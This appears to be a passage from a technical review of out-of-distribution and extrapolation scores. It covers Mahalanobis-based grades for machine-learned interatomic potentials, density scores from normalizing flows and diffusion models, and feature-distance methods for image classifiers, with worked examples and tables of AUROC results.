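Lysogorskiy and colleagues tried three sets of features. The first was the one that failed to detect stretching because its values shrank towards zero as the atoms moved apart. It originally had 7,194 numbers for each atom, so every cluster would have needed a covariance matrix with about 50 million entries. They used a fixed random projection to reduce the 7,194 numbers to 128 while roughly preserving the distances between the atoms' feature vectors.

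Values near zero looked familiar because the overall size of the features varied by several orders of magnitude in the training data. This made the covariance very large in the direction of changing size, so moving towards zero added little to the Mahalanobis distance. The researchers suggest that highly compressed atoms, which have very large features, contributed to this. Mahalanobis distance is symmetric around the mean, so a long tail of large features also makes very small ones seem ordinary. The researchers did not refit the clusters without the compressed atoms to confirm this explanation.

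The solution was to scale each atom's features to length 1 before the projection and then add three logarithms of the original lengths, giving 131 features. As a length approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so an atom that loses its neighbours now stands out.

The third set of features came from the network's last hidden layer, a common choice for such scores. It has 65 numbers, but the network computes them from only 17. Describing the positions of just seven neighbours takes 18 independent coordinates, even with rotations excluded, so different arrangements can have the same features. In pairs of arrangements constructed with 50 neighbours, the features were almost identical even though corresponding atoms were typically about 5.9 ångströms apart. No score based on these features can distinguish such a pair.

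### How well the grades rank force errors

For the main comparison, Lysogorskiy and colleagues trained three GRACE models on the same 30,000 structures from OMat24, a large collection of inorganic materials. The familiar test set had 28,406 other structures from OMat24, and the unfamiliar one had 27,488 structures from another collection, SMAX. They computed the grades from one model and used all three as an ensemble.

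The force on an atom also depends on its neighbours' surroundings, so each atom's score was averaged with those of its neighbours, giving closer neighbours more weight. The table shows the rank correlation between these averaged scores and the size of the force error.

| Score | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---:|---:|
| CALM | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| MaxVol, one active set per cluster | 0.43 | 0.61 |
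| MaxVol, one active set per element | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Ensemble of three models | 0.69 | 0.80 |

CALM and both versions of MaxVol used the same 131 features. Dividing the data into clusters improved MaxVol more than replacing it with CALM did, and clustered MaxVol and CALM were almost equal on unfamiliar data. CALM's correlations are higher on unfamiliar data, probably partly because the grades there cover a wider range.

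The ensemble was clearly the best at ranking errors, and its advantage was slightly larger than the table shows. Averaging over neighbours improved every other score but made the ensemble's worse. Without averaging, its correlations were 0.72 and 0.85, compared with 0.38 and 0.54 for CALM.

An ensemble of three takes about three times as much computation as one model, both to train and to run. CALM reuses features the model has already computed. In simulations of tungsten, it added about 6% to the running time of the smallest model and less than 1% to that of the largest. CALM and MaxVol need a similar number of multiplications to score an atom from the same features, but CALM is easier to fit to a large data set because different computers can process separate parts of the data and add up their results, whereas MaxVol has to compare candidate rows with one another.

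A simpler measure, straight-line distance to the nearest cluster centre, sometimes did better than CALM. In a separate comparison on detecting force errors above 1 eV/Å, it had an AUROC of 0.82 on unfamiliar data, compared with 0.79 for a version of CALM with eight clusters per element. On familiar data CALM did better, with 0.77 compared with 0.72.

### Error rates below and above a grade of 1

A grade of 1 marks a boundary in the training data and doesn't correspond to a fixed error. For the same reference model, without averaging over neighbours, 13% of familiar atoms with grades below 1 had a force error above 0.5 eV/Å, compared with 32% of those with grades above 1. Among unfamiliar atoms, the shares were 30% and 69%. An unfamiliar atom with a grade below 1 was therefore about as likely to have a large error as a familiar atom with a grade above 1.

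The next table gives the share of atoms with errors above 1 eV/Å in more detail.

| CALM grade | Familiar atoms | Unfamiliar atoms |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 2.7% | 10.7% |
| 0.75 to 1 | 6.0% | 19.5% |
| 1 to 1.5 | 9.1% | 32.5% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 13.5% | 52.7% |
| 2 to 5 | 17.2% | 51.8% |
| Above 5 | 17.9% | 65.4% |

The risk rises gradually as the grade passes 1. It also differs so much between the two data sets that users need reference calculations for their own materials to convert grades into error rates, as Lysogorskiy and colleagues point out.

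Two larger models show how the grade depends on the training data. A model trained only on OMat24 gave 28.9% of SMAX atoms an averaged grade above 1. Its mean force error was 0.123 eV/Å for atoms with grades below 1 and 8.4 eV/Å for those above, although a few extreme configurations contributed much of the larger error. A similar model trained on both collections gave only 3.0% of SMAX atoms a grade above 1.

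The grade can also show which part of a material is unfamiliar. In a small model trained on perfect aluminium crystals and tested on crystals with defects, the grade was highest beside a missing atom or at a free surface, and it returned to normal within a few layers of atoms. In another model, trained on mixtures of molybdenum and tungsten with up to 25% tungsten, the average grade of the tungsten atoms passed 1 when 37.5% of their nearest neighbours were tungsten. The two metals form crystals with almost the same spacing, so the change came mainly from the chemistry.

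When most inputs are familiar, rejecting those with a grade above 1 has less effect. In a test of predicted formation energies for more than 200,000 crystals, doing so removed 20% of them and reduced the average error from 17.7 to 16.3 millielectronvolts per atom. In a test on the thermal conductivity of 103 materials, only two had a grade above 1. The model had predicted both accurately, so removing them slightly increased the average error.

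### Searching for unfamiliar configurations

Researchers can also use the grade to look for new training data. The CALM grade changes smoothly as atoms move, except where an atom switches from one cluster to another, so a simulation can add a small force that pushes the atoms towards higher grades. Computing this force adds about 30% to the running time of the smaller GRACE models and 77% for the largest one tested.

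Lysogorskiy and colleagues tried this with aluminium. They started with 50 configurations and added 200 more, either from an ordinary simulation or from one steered toward high grades. For liquid aluminium, the force error was 37.9 meV/Å with the ordinary configurations and 18.4 meV/Å with the high-grade ones, but below about 700 K the ordinary configurations gave slightly better results. In the same experiment with silicon, adding high-grade configurations made the potential less accurate near room temperature than it had been with only the original 50.

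Podryabinkin and Shapeev had found a similar trade-off in lithium. A potential trained on crystals at 300 K had a typical force error of 0.016 eV/Å at that temperature but 12.1 eV/Å on the liquid at 900 K. Training on configurations from 900 K reduced the error on the liquid to 0.062 eV/Å but nearly doubled the error on the crystal, to 0.030 eV/Å.

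## Probability density under a generative model

The CALM grade describes each cluster of training data by a mean and a covariance, which define a Gaussian distribution. The negative logarithm of the Gaussian's density at any point is M²/2 plus a constant, where M is the point's Mahalanobis distance from the mean. Mahalanobis distance is therefore a density score for data in elliptical clusters. A more flexible model can learn the density of data with almost any shape.

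In 1994, Bishop proposed estimating the density p(x) of a neural network's training inputs and flagging new inputs where it is low. The network has seen few examples in these regions, so its predictions there are less reliable. He demonstrated the idea on a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines. The extrapolation score is −log p(x), and one natural threshold is the score's 95th percentile over the training distribution.

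In the eight-point example, the result depends on which density we fit. The table gives −log p(x) in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, first for a single Gaussian and then for an equal mixture of two Gaussians, one per square.

| Input | One Gaussian | One Gaussian per square |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gap point (5,5) | 3.0 | 81.5 |
| Training point (1,1) | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| Edge point (0,2) | 7.4 | 6.1 |
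| (17,17) | 6.5 | 226.1 |

A single Gaussian gives the gap point a higher density than the edge point, by 4.4 nats or a factor of about 80. A model with one Gaussian per square gives the gap point a lower density than the edge point, by about 75 nats or a factor of more than 10³². The second model fits the training points better, with an average score of 2.1 compared with 4.0 for the first.

### How a normalizing flow computes a density

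A few Gaussians cannot describe photographs well. A normalizing flow is a neural network that computes an invertible function f, which turns each input x into an equally long list of numbers z. Training chooses f so that z follows a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian with independent coordinates. The density of x is then

log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The first term is the Gaussian log density of the transformed input. The second accounts for how much f stretches or shrinks the space around x. For example, if x is Gaussian with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, then f(x) = (x − 5)/2 follows a standard Gaussian. This function halves every length, so the determinant is 1/2, and the density at x is half the standard Gaussian density at f(x).

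For an image with 3,072 numbers, the determinant of a general 3,072 by 3,072 matrix would take too long to compute at every training step. Flows such as Glow use layers that make the determinant easy to compute. Each layer splits the numbers into two halves and leaves one half unchanged. A network uses the unchanged half to compute a scale and a shift for every number in the other half. Inverting the layer is simple because the unchanged half is enough to recompute the scales and shifts. The logarithm of the determinant is the sum of the logarithms of the scales. Glow stacks many such layers and mixes the numbers between layers. One pass through the full model gives the exact density of an image.

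Researchers usually report the score in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values. Each value has 256 possible levels, so a model that assigned every image the same probability would score 8.

### House numbers and photographs

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow on the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10 and then tested it on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Glow gave the house numbers a higher density than the CIFAR-10 test images, when it should have given them a lower one. The house numbers averaged 2.389 bits per dimension and the CIFAR-10 test images 3.464, where fewer bits mean a higher density. Over 3,072 dimensions, this gap of 1.075 comes to about 3,300 bits per image.

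Overfitting cannot explain the result, because the CIFAR-10 training images averaged 3.386 bits, almost the same as the test images. A few odd images cannot explain it either, because nearly the whole distribution of house-number scores was shifted. A flow trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, also gave 2.958 bits for clothes and 1.833 for the handwritten digits of MNIST. Nalisnick and colleagues saw the same reversal with two other kinds of generative model. The reversal was present throughout training, and averaging the densities of five flows hardly changed it.

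The effect depends on which dataset the flow is trained on. A flow trained on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, gives CIFAR-10 images a lower density, as Bishop's proposal requires. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) repeated both tests with a newer type of flow and got an AUROC of 0.105 with CIFAR-10 as the training set and 0.980 with SVHN. Reversing the sign of the score would therefore fix detection for the flow trained on CIFAR-10 but make it fail for the one trained on SVHN.

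### Smooth images and low-level statistics

One explanation is that density depends mostly on fine detail, such as how predictable each pixel is from its neighbours, and little on what the picture shows. Photos of house numbers tend to have large, smooth areas of colour. The highest-density images that Nalisnick and colleagues found for their CIFAR-10 flow were each a single flat colour, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

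Nalisnick and colleagues also derived an approximate result for flows that stretch space by the same factor everywhere. If two data sets have the same mean, the one with less variance gets the higher average density, whatever the flow's parameters. Images of house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images, but 11% to 21% less variance, depending on the colour channel. To test this explanation, they made images greyer, which reduces their variance, and the density rose.

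The difference in the variance of individual pixels explains the direction of the gap but only part of its size. If pixels were independent and Gaussian, it would account for only about 0.13 of the observed 1.075 bits per dimension. The rest presumably comes from the relationships between pixels.

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, use a more general formula from Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem. Let P be the training distribution, Q the distribution of unfamiliar inputs and p the model's density. Then

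average score on Q − average score on P = H(Q) − H(P) + KL(Q‖p) − KL(P‖p)

The entropy H is the average score that a distribution's own inputs would get from a perfect model of that distribution. The divergence KL is how much using p instead raises that average, and it is never negative. If p models P perfectly, the last term is zero, but the scores are still reversed if H(Q) is lower than H(P) by more than KL(Q‖p). This also explains the asymmetry, since the difference in entropy works against detection when the unfamiliar images are simpler than the training images and helps when they are more complex.

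Kim and Yoon tested the role of entropy by adding random noise to the house-number images and leaving the CIFAR-10 images unchanged. Detection improved steadily as the noise increased, and the AUROC approached 1 once the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or fewer than three of the 256 brightness levels. People can hardly see noise that weak, so the experiment is strong evidence that fine detail dominates the density.

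### Dense regions that hold little probability

A second explanation starts from the difference between density and probability. A region's probability is its density times its volume, so a region can be very dense but have so little volume that the model almost never samples from it.

In a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the densest point is the origin. The squared distance of a sample from the origin is the sum of 3,072 squared normal variables, each with an average of 1. Samples therefore lie about √3,072, or 55, units from the origin, with a standard deviation of only 0.7. The log density is about 1,536 nats higher at the origin than at a typical sample, but there is so little volume near the origin that samples practically never land there. Nearly all samples land in a region that information theorists call the typical set.

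Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) suggested in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* that images of house numbers have high density but are atypical in the same way. They noted in support that a flow trained on CIFAR-10 never generates images that look like house numbers, even though it assigns them higher density than CIFAR-10 images.

The densities of familiar photographs vary more than the Gaussian example suggests. Samples from the Gaussian all have nearly the same density, with a standard deviation in their scores of just 0.018 bits per dimension. When Bomatter and colleagues scored CIFAR-10 and SVHN test images together, the images with the highest and lowest densities both came from CIFAR-10, the familiar set.

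Kamkari and colleagues gave a related explanation in 2024, based on local intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which data can vary around a point. A strip in the plane that is one unit long and a millionth of a unit wide has a probability of only 0.001, even if the density there is 1,000. Smooth images may occupy such a region if they vary in few directions. Kamkari and colleagues therefore accept an input only if its density and local intrinsic dimension are both high. Estimating the dimension requires the full matrix ∂f/∂x, which has more than nine million entries for a CIFAR-10 image. According to Bomatter and colleagues, this is feasible for Glow but prohibitively slow for newer flows.

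Other researchers attribute the reversal to estimation error in the models. Lily Zhang, Mark Goldstein and Rajesh Ranganath argued in 2021 that photographs and house numbers don't overlap, so a perfect model of the photographs would give the house numbers a density of zero. But Le Lan and Dinh (2020) point out in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even the slightest Gaussian noise in the images makes both densities positive everywhere. Better training doesn't reliably fix the problem either. Montazeran and Köthe (2025) found in *OOD Detection with Immature Models* that flows stopped early often detect unfamiliar images as well as fully trained ones, or better.

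### Changing the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh also show that a density ranking depends on how we choose to record the data. If z = f(x) is an invertible change of coordinates, then

p_Z(z) = p_X(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|

Suppose a positive quantity x has density e⁻ˣ. The density is higher at x = 0.1 than at x = 2 (0.90 compared with 0.14). If we record the natural logarithm of x instead, we multiply each density by x, which gives 0.09 and 0.27. The ranking reverses, although the data are the same and both densities are exact.

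For any positive, continuous density p on a convex region and any continuous target s that stays above some positive number, Le Lan and Dinh construct coordinates in which the density at every point equals s. They replace only the last coordinate, using the integral of p/s along it. In two or more dimensions, they can also swap the densities of two chosen points without changing the overall distribution. So training a network to produce features with a standard Gaussian distribution doesn't guarantee a meaningful density ranking.

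In their example with coloured pixels, nearly all the pixels are close to black, with values between 0 and 10 in each of the three colour channels, and about one in a thousand is white. The white pixels stand out to a person, but their values span a range of only 1 in each channel. They therefore occupy a thousandth of the dark pixels' volume, so their density is about the same. A density score misses them and flags only an even rarer shade of dark grey.

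Le Lan and Dinh explicitly base their argument on the principle that, with unlimited data, whether an input is an anomaly should not depend on how we record it. Someone could object that pixel values are a sensible choice and arbitrary distortions are irrelevant. The theorem shows that an accurate density is not enough and that the choice of coordinates needs its own justification, though pixel densities might still work. Le Lan and Dinh add that cameras and image processing already transform the data in ways that nobody chose with anomaly detection in mind.

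A ratio of two densities does not depend on the choice of coordinates, because a change of coordinates divides both densities by the same determinant. Paplhám and colleagues noted that such a ratio is also the best possible score for separating two known distributions. Bishop's rule is the special case where the second distribution is uniform. For images, a uniform distribution produces random static, so raw density is best suited to detecting static, and there is no particular reason to expect it to detect images of house numbers.

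### Three corrections to the score

The typicality test flags inputs whose density is unusually high as well as those whose density is unusually low. Its score is

T(x) = | −log p(x) − Ĥ |

where Ĥ is the average of −log p over the training set. With the single Gaussian in the eight-point example, Ĥ is 4.0, so T is 1.0 for the gap point and 3.4 for the edge point. No training point has a value above 0.61. The test can therefore flag the gap point for being too dense, though it still ranks the edge point as further out.

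Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) applied the test to batches of images, using the batch average of −log p in the formula. To set the threshold, they repeatedly drew batches from familiar images kept out of training and took the 99th percentile of their T values. The table shows the share of unfamiliar batches that the test flagged when the model was Glow. The test wrongly flagged only 1% or 2% of familiar batches.

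| Training data | Unfamiliar data | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | House numbers | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |

Larger batches help because averaging reduces the random variation between images, but all the images in a batch must come from the same source. The test also fails if the densities of familiar and unfamiliar images match. When Glow was trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the scores of CelebA and CIFAR images peaked at almost the same value, and no threshold could reliably separate them. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, the test flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images in each.

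A likelihood ratio compares the model with a second model of the background:

R(x) = log p₀(x) − log p(x)

*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) proposed this correction after finding that background statistics distort the densities of models that generate images pixel by pixel. The background model p₀ is trained on inputs with added noise, which destroys their meaningful content but preserves much of the background. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains the formula by splitting each density into a background factor and a foreground factor. If the background factor is the same in both models, it cancels and only the foreground affects the score. The correction improved detection on images and genetic sequences, but it requires a second model and a suitable kind of noise.

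The complexity correction, which Serrà and colleagues proposed in 2020, replaces the background model with an ordinary file compressor:

C(x) = bits per dimension under the model − bits per dimension as a PNG file

Suppose a familiar photograph takes 3.5 bits under the model and 6 as a PNG file, while an image of a house number takes 2.4 and 4. Subtracting the PNG figure from the model's gives corrected scores of −2.5 and −1.6, so the house number now correctly scores higher. This correction needs no second network, but it does need a compressor suited to the type of data.

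### Flow methods in 2026

Bomatter and colleagues compared these scores on single images and added a new method, SITN. It runs a flow backwards to turn an image into noise. For a familiar image, the resulting 3,072 numbers should look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution. One statistic tests whether the numbers follow that distribution, and another tests for repeating patterns among them. SITN converts each statistic to its rank among the values for familiar images and uses the higher rank.

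The table gives the AUROC for each pair of data sets, with the training set first. All images were 32 by 32 pixels.

| Data sets | Density | Typicality | Complexity | SITN |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.782 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10, CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.615 | 0.671 |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.729 | 0.986 |
| SVHN, CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.884 | 0.996 |
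| CelebA, CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.224 | 0.910 |
| CelebA, SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.077 | 0.986 |

Typicality and the complexity correction fix the best-known failure but make detection worse on some other dataset pairs. SITN does best on every pair except one, where raw density is almost perfect. But it has trouble telling faces from CIFAR-10 images when CIFAR-10 is the training set. It also wrongly flags some familiar images with large plain backgrounds, because the flow doesn't turn those areas into proper noise.

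The two SITN statistics take little computation, roughly d log d operations for d pixel values. Running the flow backwards takes the most computation, since it requires repeated evaluations of the network. SITN doesn't need the determinant term, so it takes less computation than calculating a density with the same flow.

Kim and Yoon reached still higher values, but mostly with information from outside the flow. Their method, SPEM, uses the features of a classifier trained on ImageNet to measure how similar each test image is to the training images. It then adds noise to the test image, with more noise for less similar images, and scores the result by its density under the flow. With CIFAR-10 as the training set and house numbers as the unfamiliar data, this raised the AUROC from 0.026 to 0.992. But similarity alone reached 0.995 without the flow, and the flow reached 0.994 when given only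 the noise, without the image. Similarity alone did about as well or better on all ten pairs of data sets, so the high values are evidence for the classifier's features rather than for density.

Their tests also show that the earlier corrections are unreliable. A likelihood ratio raised the AUROC for house numbers to 0.851, but lowered the AUROC from 0.979 to 0.087 when MNIST was the training set and Fashion-MNIST was the unfamiliar data. The complexity correction had an AUROC of 0.800 with CelebA and SVHN, but Bomatter and colleagues measured 0.077 on the same pair with a different flow.

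### Scores from diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to recover images after random noise of varying strength has been added to them. The density of an image under such a model is no more reliable than under a flow for detecting images outside the training data. In Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic's *DUO* (2026), this density had an average AUROC of 0.584 over 12 pairs of data sets.

A common alternative is reconstruction error. The method adds noise to the test image, uses the model to remove it, and measures how far the result is from the original. It assumes that a model restores familiar images more accurately, which is not always true. The denoiser with the lowest squared error predicts the average of all the training images that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by their probability.

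This can go wrong in the eight-point example. With overwhelming noise, an input could have come from either square, so the best prediction is the overall mean, (5,5). The reconstruction error is then 0 for the gap point, 5.83 for the edge point and at least 5.66 for every training point. With very little noise, the best prediction is the nearest training point, so the error is 5.66 for the gap point, 1 for the edge point and 0 for the training points. Javid and colleagues prove a similar result for training data on two parallel sheets and unfamiliar data midway between them.

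The DUO method adds a second measurement to the reconstruction error. It nudges the noisy image in 32 random directions and records how strongly the network's internal features respond. When the data lie on two sheets, uncertainty about which sheet an input came from can produce a strong response even if the reconstruction is good. DUO uses only familiar images to choose which layer's features to measure and how to weight the two measurements.

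Javid and colleagues compared DUO with several earlier methods. DDPM-OOD measures reconstruction error at many noise levels, and LMD hides parts of an image and measures how well the model fills them in. EigenScore estimates the uncertainty of the restored image. DiffPath follows the path between an image and noise, and GEPC checks whether the model treats transformed copies of an image consistently. The table gives the average AUROC over the 12 pairs drawn from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA, and the computation required per image on one Nvidia A100 processor.

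| Method | Average AUROC | Network evaluations | Seconds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LMD | 0.771 | 10,000 | 190.85 |
| DiffPath | 0.784 | 10 | 0.29 |
| GEPC | 0.784 | 16 | 0.15 |
| DDPM-OOD | 0.817 | 350 | 3.62 |
| EigenScore | 0.838 | 7,000 | 9.48 |
| DUO | 0.897 | 197 | 0.28 |

DUO takes about as long as DiffPath despite needing many more evaluations, because it can run them in parallel. Its average AUROC combines very different results for different pairs of datasets. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, the AUROC was 0.986 for house numbers and 0.876 for CIFAR-100. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, it was 0.657 for CIFAR-10 and 0.544 for faces.

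Image preparation can also produce misleadingly high AUROC values. CelebA photographs are larger than CIFAR-10 images, so researchers have to resize one set. Bomatter and colleagues cite an experiment in which DiffPath had an AUROC of 0.999 when the CIFAR-10 images were enlarged, which blurred them, and 0.502 when the CelebA photographs were reduced.

Results for the same method can differ greatly between papers. *Geometry over Density* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.085 for DDPM-OOD on CIFAR-10 against house numbers, while the DUO paper reports 0.944. The new method in *Geometry over Density* describes each image by the total size of the noise the model predicts and by how much that prediction changes between noise levels. It then measures the distance to 100 familiar images. Its AUROC averaged 0.937 over 12 pairs of datasets, but was only 0.547 for CIFAR-10 against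 CIFAR-100.

Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026), in *Backbone-Equated Diffusion OOD via Sparse Internal Snapshots*, tried to make comparisons fairer by giving every method the same diffusion models, noise levels and image preparation. They used two types of diffusion model and averaged the results over 12 pairs. DDPM-OOD had an AUROC of about 0.55 with 364 network evaluations per image, DiffPath had 0.78 to 0.79 with 10, and the best method had 0.89 to 0.92 with one.

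The low value for DDPM-OOD is partly due to the test's design. Detecting unfamiliar inputs by reconstruction error depends on the model having learned the familiar images, but Rouzoumka and colleagues used models trained on CIFAR-10 even when the familiar data were house numbers or faces. The same method ranked best when they repeated the test with models trained on faces.

That method adds a little noise to the image and summarises the network's features at one or two internal layers. Its score is the average squared distance of those features from their mean on familiar images, with each feature measured in units of its own standard deviation. This is a Mahalanobis distance that leaves out the correlations between features. The score uses neither density nor reconstruction.

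## Distances between the internal features of image classifiers

Several of the strongest scores in the comparisons of generative models used distances between a network's features instead of densities. An image classifier computes such features for every prediction. ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, reduces each image to 2,048 numbers at its last hidden layer and combines these into one number for each class, called a logit. It predicts the class with the largest logit.

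Researchers pass the training images through the trained classifier and keep the features from a late layer. They then score a new image by how far its features lie from the stored ones. The classifier doesn't change, so they can add the score to a network that is already in use. They assume that familiar images occupy a limited region of feature space and that unfamiliar images fall outside it.

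### Baselines from the classifier's output

The simplest scores use only the logits f₁, …, f_C. The softmax function turns them into probabilities, p_c = exp(f_c) / Σ exp(f_j), and the maximum softmax probability baseline uses 1 minus the largest probability as the extrapolation score. The energy score is −log Σ exp(f_j), which also reflects the overall size of the logits. For example, logits of (2, 0) and (12, 10) both give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, but their energy scores are −2.1 and −12.1, so an image with the second pair of logits counts as more familiar. Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyst*, tested both scores on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The average AUROC over four unfamiliar data sets was 0.828 for the softmax baseline and 0.871 for the energy score.

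### Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class

In 2018, Kimin Lee and colleagues proposed a Mahalanobis distance with a separate mean for each class. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Compute the features z of every training image.
2. Average the features within each class c to get the class mean μ_c.
3. Subtract the class mean from each image's features, and compute one covariance matrix S from the differences.
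4. For a new image, compute M_c² = (z − μ_c)′S⁻¹(z − μ_c) for every class and take the smallest value.

The classes share one covariance matrix because most have too few images to estimate their own. ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per class, and a covariance matrix of 2,048 features can be inverted only if it is estimated from more than 2,048 images. The score therefore assumes that all classes form elliptical clouds of the same size and shape.

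Relative Mahalanobis distance, which Jie Ren and colleagues proposed in 2021, subtracts the squared distance M₀² from the mean of the whole training set, using the covariance of the whole training set:

R = (smallest M_c²) − M₀²

R is in effect a likelihood ratio, like one of the corrections for generative models, with a single Gaussian as the background model.

The eight-point example shows what the subtraction does if each square is a class.

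| Input | Smallest M_c² | M₀² | R |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gap point (5,5) | 162 | 0 | 162 |
| Training point (1,1) | 2 | 0.79 | 1.21 |
| Edge point (0,2) | 10 | 8.79 | 1.21 |

The edge point gets the same relative distance as the training point (1,1). The two differ only in the direction across the diagonal, where the variance is 0.25 both within each square and in the data as a whole, so the subtraction cancels the difference. Relative distance mainly reflects the directions in which the classes differ. This reduces noise from the other directions, but it can also miss an unfamiliar input such as the point (−50, 52), which also has a relative distance of 1.21.

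Maximilian Mueller and Matthias Hein found in 2025 that dividing each image's feature vector by its length before fitting the Gaussians made detection more reliable across different networks. However, this discards any information in the length. In the eight-point example, (1,1), (9,9), (10,10) and the gap point would all become the same point.

### Distance to the k-th nearest neighbour

In 2022, Yiyou Sun and colleagues measured distance without assuming that the classes have a particular shape. Their method stores every training image's features, scaled to length 1. For a new image, it computes the distance to each stored image and returns the k-th smallest. With k = 1, this is the distance to the nearest training example, as in environmental mapping but without weights for the features. A larger k makes the score less sensitive to a single unusual training image.

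The choice of k can reverse the ranking. The table gives the distances for the eight-point example, without scaling the points to length 1.

| k | Gap point | Edge point |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5.7 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 6.4 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 6.4 | 11.4 |

Each square has only four points, so the edge point's fifth neighbour is in the other square. The gap point lies midway between the squares, so its fifth neighbour is hardly farther away than its first. With k = 5, even the training points look unfamiliar. If we leave each one out in turn, its fifth neighbour is at least 12.0 away, which is farther than either test point's fifth neighbour.

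The same problem can arise with rare kinds of image. If k is 50 and the training set has only 20 photographs of a dog breed, the score of a new photograph of that breed depends on how far away the other breeds are. A good k is therefore smaller than the smallest group of images that should count as familiar.

### The Vendi Novelty Score

Another approach is to measure how much a new image would add to the diversity of the training images. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) bases its method on the Vendi score, which estimates the number of distinct kinds of item in a collection.

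To compute the Vendi score of n images, scale their features to length 1, calculate the cosine similarity of every pair, and divide the resulting matrix by n. The eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ of this matrix add up to 1. One version of the Vendi score is

V = 1 / (λ₁² + … + λₙ²)

Two images with identical features have one eigenvalue of 1 and a Vendi score of 1. Adding a third identical image leaves the score at 1. If the third image's features are instead at right angles to theirs, the eigenvalues are 2/3 and 1/3, and the score rises to 1.8.

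The novelty of a new image relative to a class is the increase in log V when the image joins that class. For a large class of n images, this is approximately

(2/n) × (1 − a/b)

Here a is the average squared cosine similarity between the new image and the images in the class, and b is the same average over all pairs of images in the class. So an image is novel if it resembles the class less than members of the class resemble one another.

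Pasarkar and Dieng simplify the calculation by describing each class by its largest eigenvalue and the corresponding direction in feature space. A new image's novelty then depends on the angle between its features and this direction. Keeping up to 50 directions per class changed the average AUROC by only about 0.001.

The full score multiplies each class's novelty by n, to remove the effect of class size, and adds up the results for the classes to which the classifier assigns the highest probabilities. More probable classes get more weight. The score can also subtract a similar quantity for the whole training set, as relative Mahalanobis distance does. Pasarkar and Dieng chose values for the three settings that control these steps using images of random noise as the unfamiliar data.

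The class probabilities improve detection much more on some networks than on others. When Pasarkar and Dieng used the lowest novelty over all classes instead of the weighted sum, the average AUROC on ImageNet fell from 0.893 to 0.850 with ResNet-50, but only from 0.875 to 0.873 with ViT-B/16, a transformer.

The method works with very little training data. With 1% of ImageNet's training images, or about 13 per class, the average AUROC over three networks was 0.890, compared with 0.886 with all of them. The difference is smaller than the reported uncertainty of 0.007, so the smaller sample worked about as well as the full set. A few images are enough to estimate one direction per class, and the class probabilities don't depend on the stored images.

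A simpler score gives a similar result. Wang and Xiao (2026), in *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, averaged the features of 12 training images from each ImageNet class and measured the angle between a new image's features and the nearest average. When the unfamiliar images came from OpenImage-O, a collection of varied photographs, this score had an AUROC of 0.912, compared with 0.848 for maximum softmax probability.

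### Memory and time for ImageNet

The methods differ most in how much they must store. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images. The figures in the table are based on 2,048 features per image and four bytes per number. The multiplication counts exclude those needed to run the classifier.

| Score | What it stores | Memory | Multiplications per image |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Class-wise Mahalanobis | 1,000 means, one covariance matrix | 25 MB | 6 million |
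| k-th nearest neighbour | 1.28 million feature vectors | 10.5 GB | 2.6 billion |
| Vendi Novelty Score | 1,000 directions and eigenvalues | 8 MB | 2 million or fewer |

ResNet-50 needs about 4 billion multiplications per image, so comparing a new image with every stored one increases the computation by more than half. Storing only a sample of the training images or using an approximate search reduces the added computation.

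The figure for Mahalanobis distance depends on an efficient implementation. The classes share a covariance matrix, so a program can transform the features once and then compute straight-line distances to the 1,000 transformed means. Multiplying by the matrix separately for every class would take about 4 billion multiplications.

Pasarkar and Dieng give this larger growth rate for Mahalanobis methods, which probably explains much of why these methods are slow. On one Nvidia A6000 processor with ResNet-50, the normalised relative distance took 64.7 milliseconds per image, including the time to run the network. The Vendi Novelty Score took 0.78 milliseconds, and a score based only on the logits took 0.59.

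### Results on OpenOOD

Two papers from 2026 report results on OpenOOD v1.5, and their values for the softmax baseline agree. The first table is for ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The near OOD images come from SSB-hard and NINCO, and the far ones from iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. FPR95 here is the share of familiar images flagged when the threshold catches 95% of unfamiliar ones.

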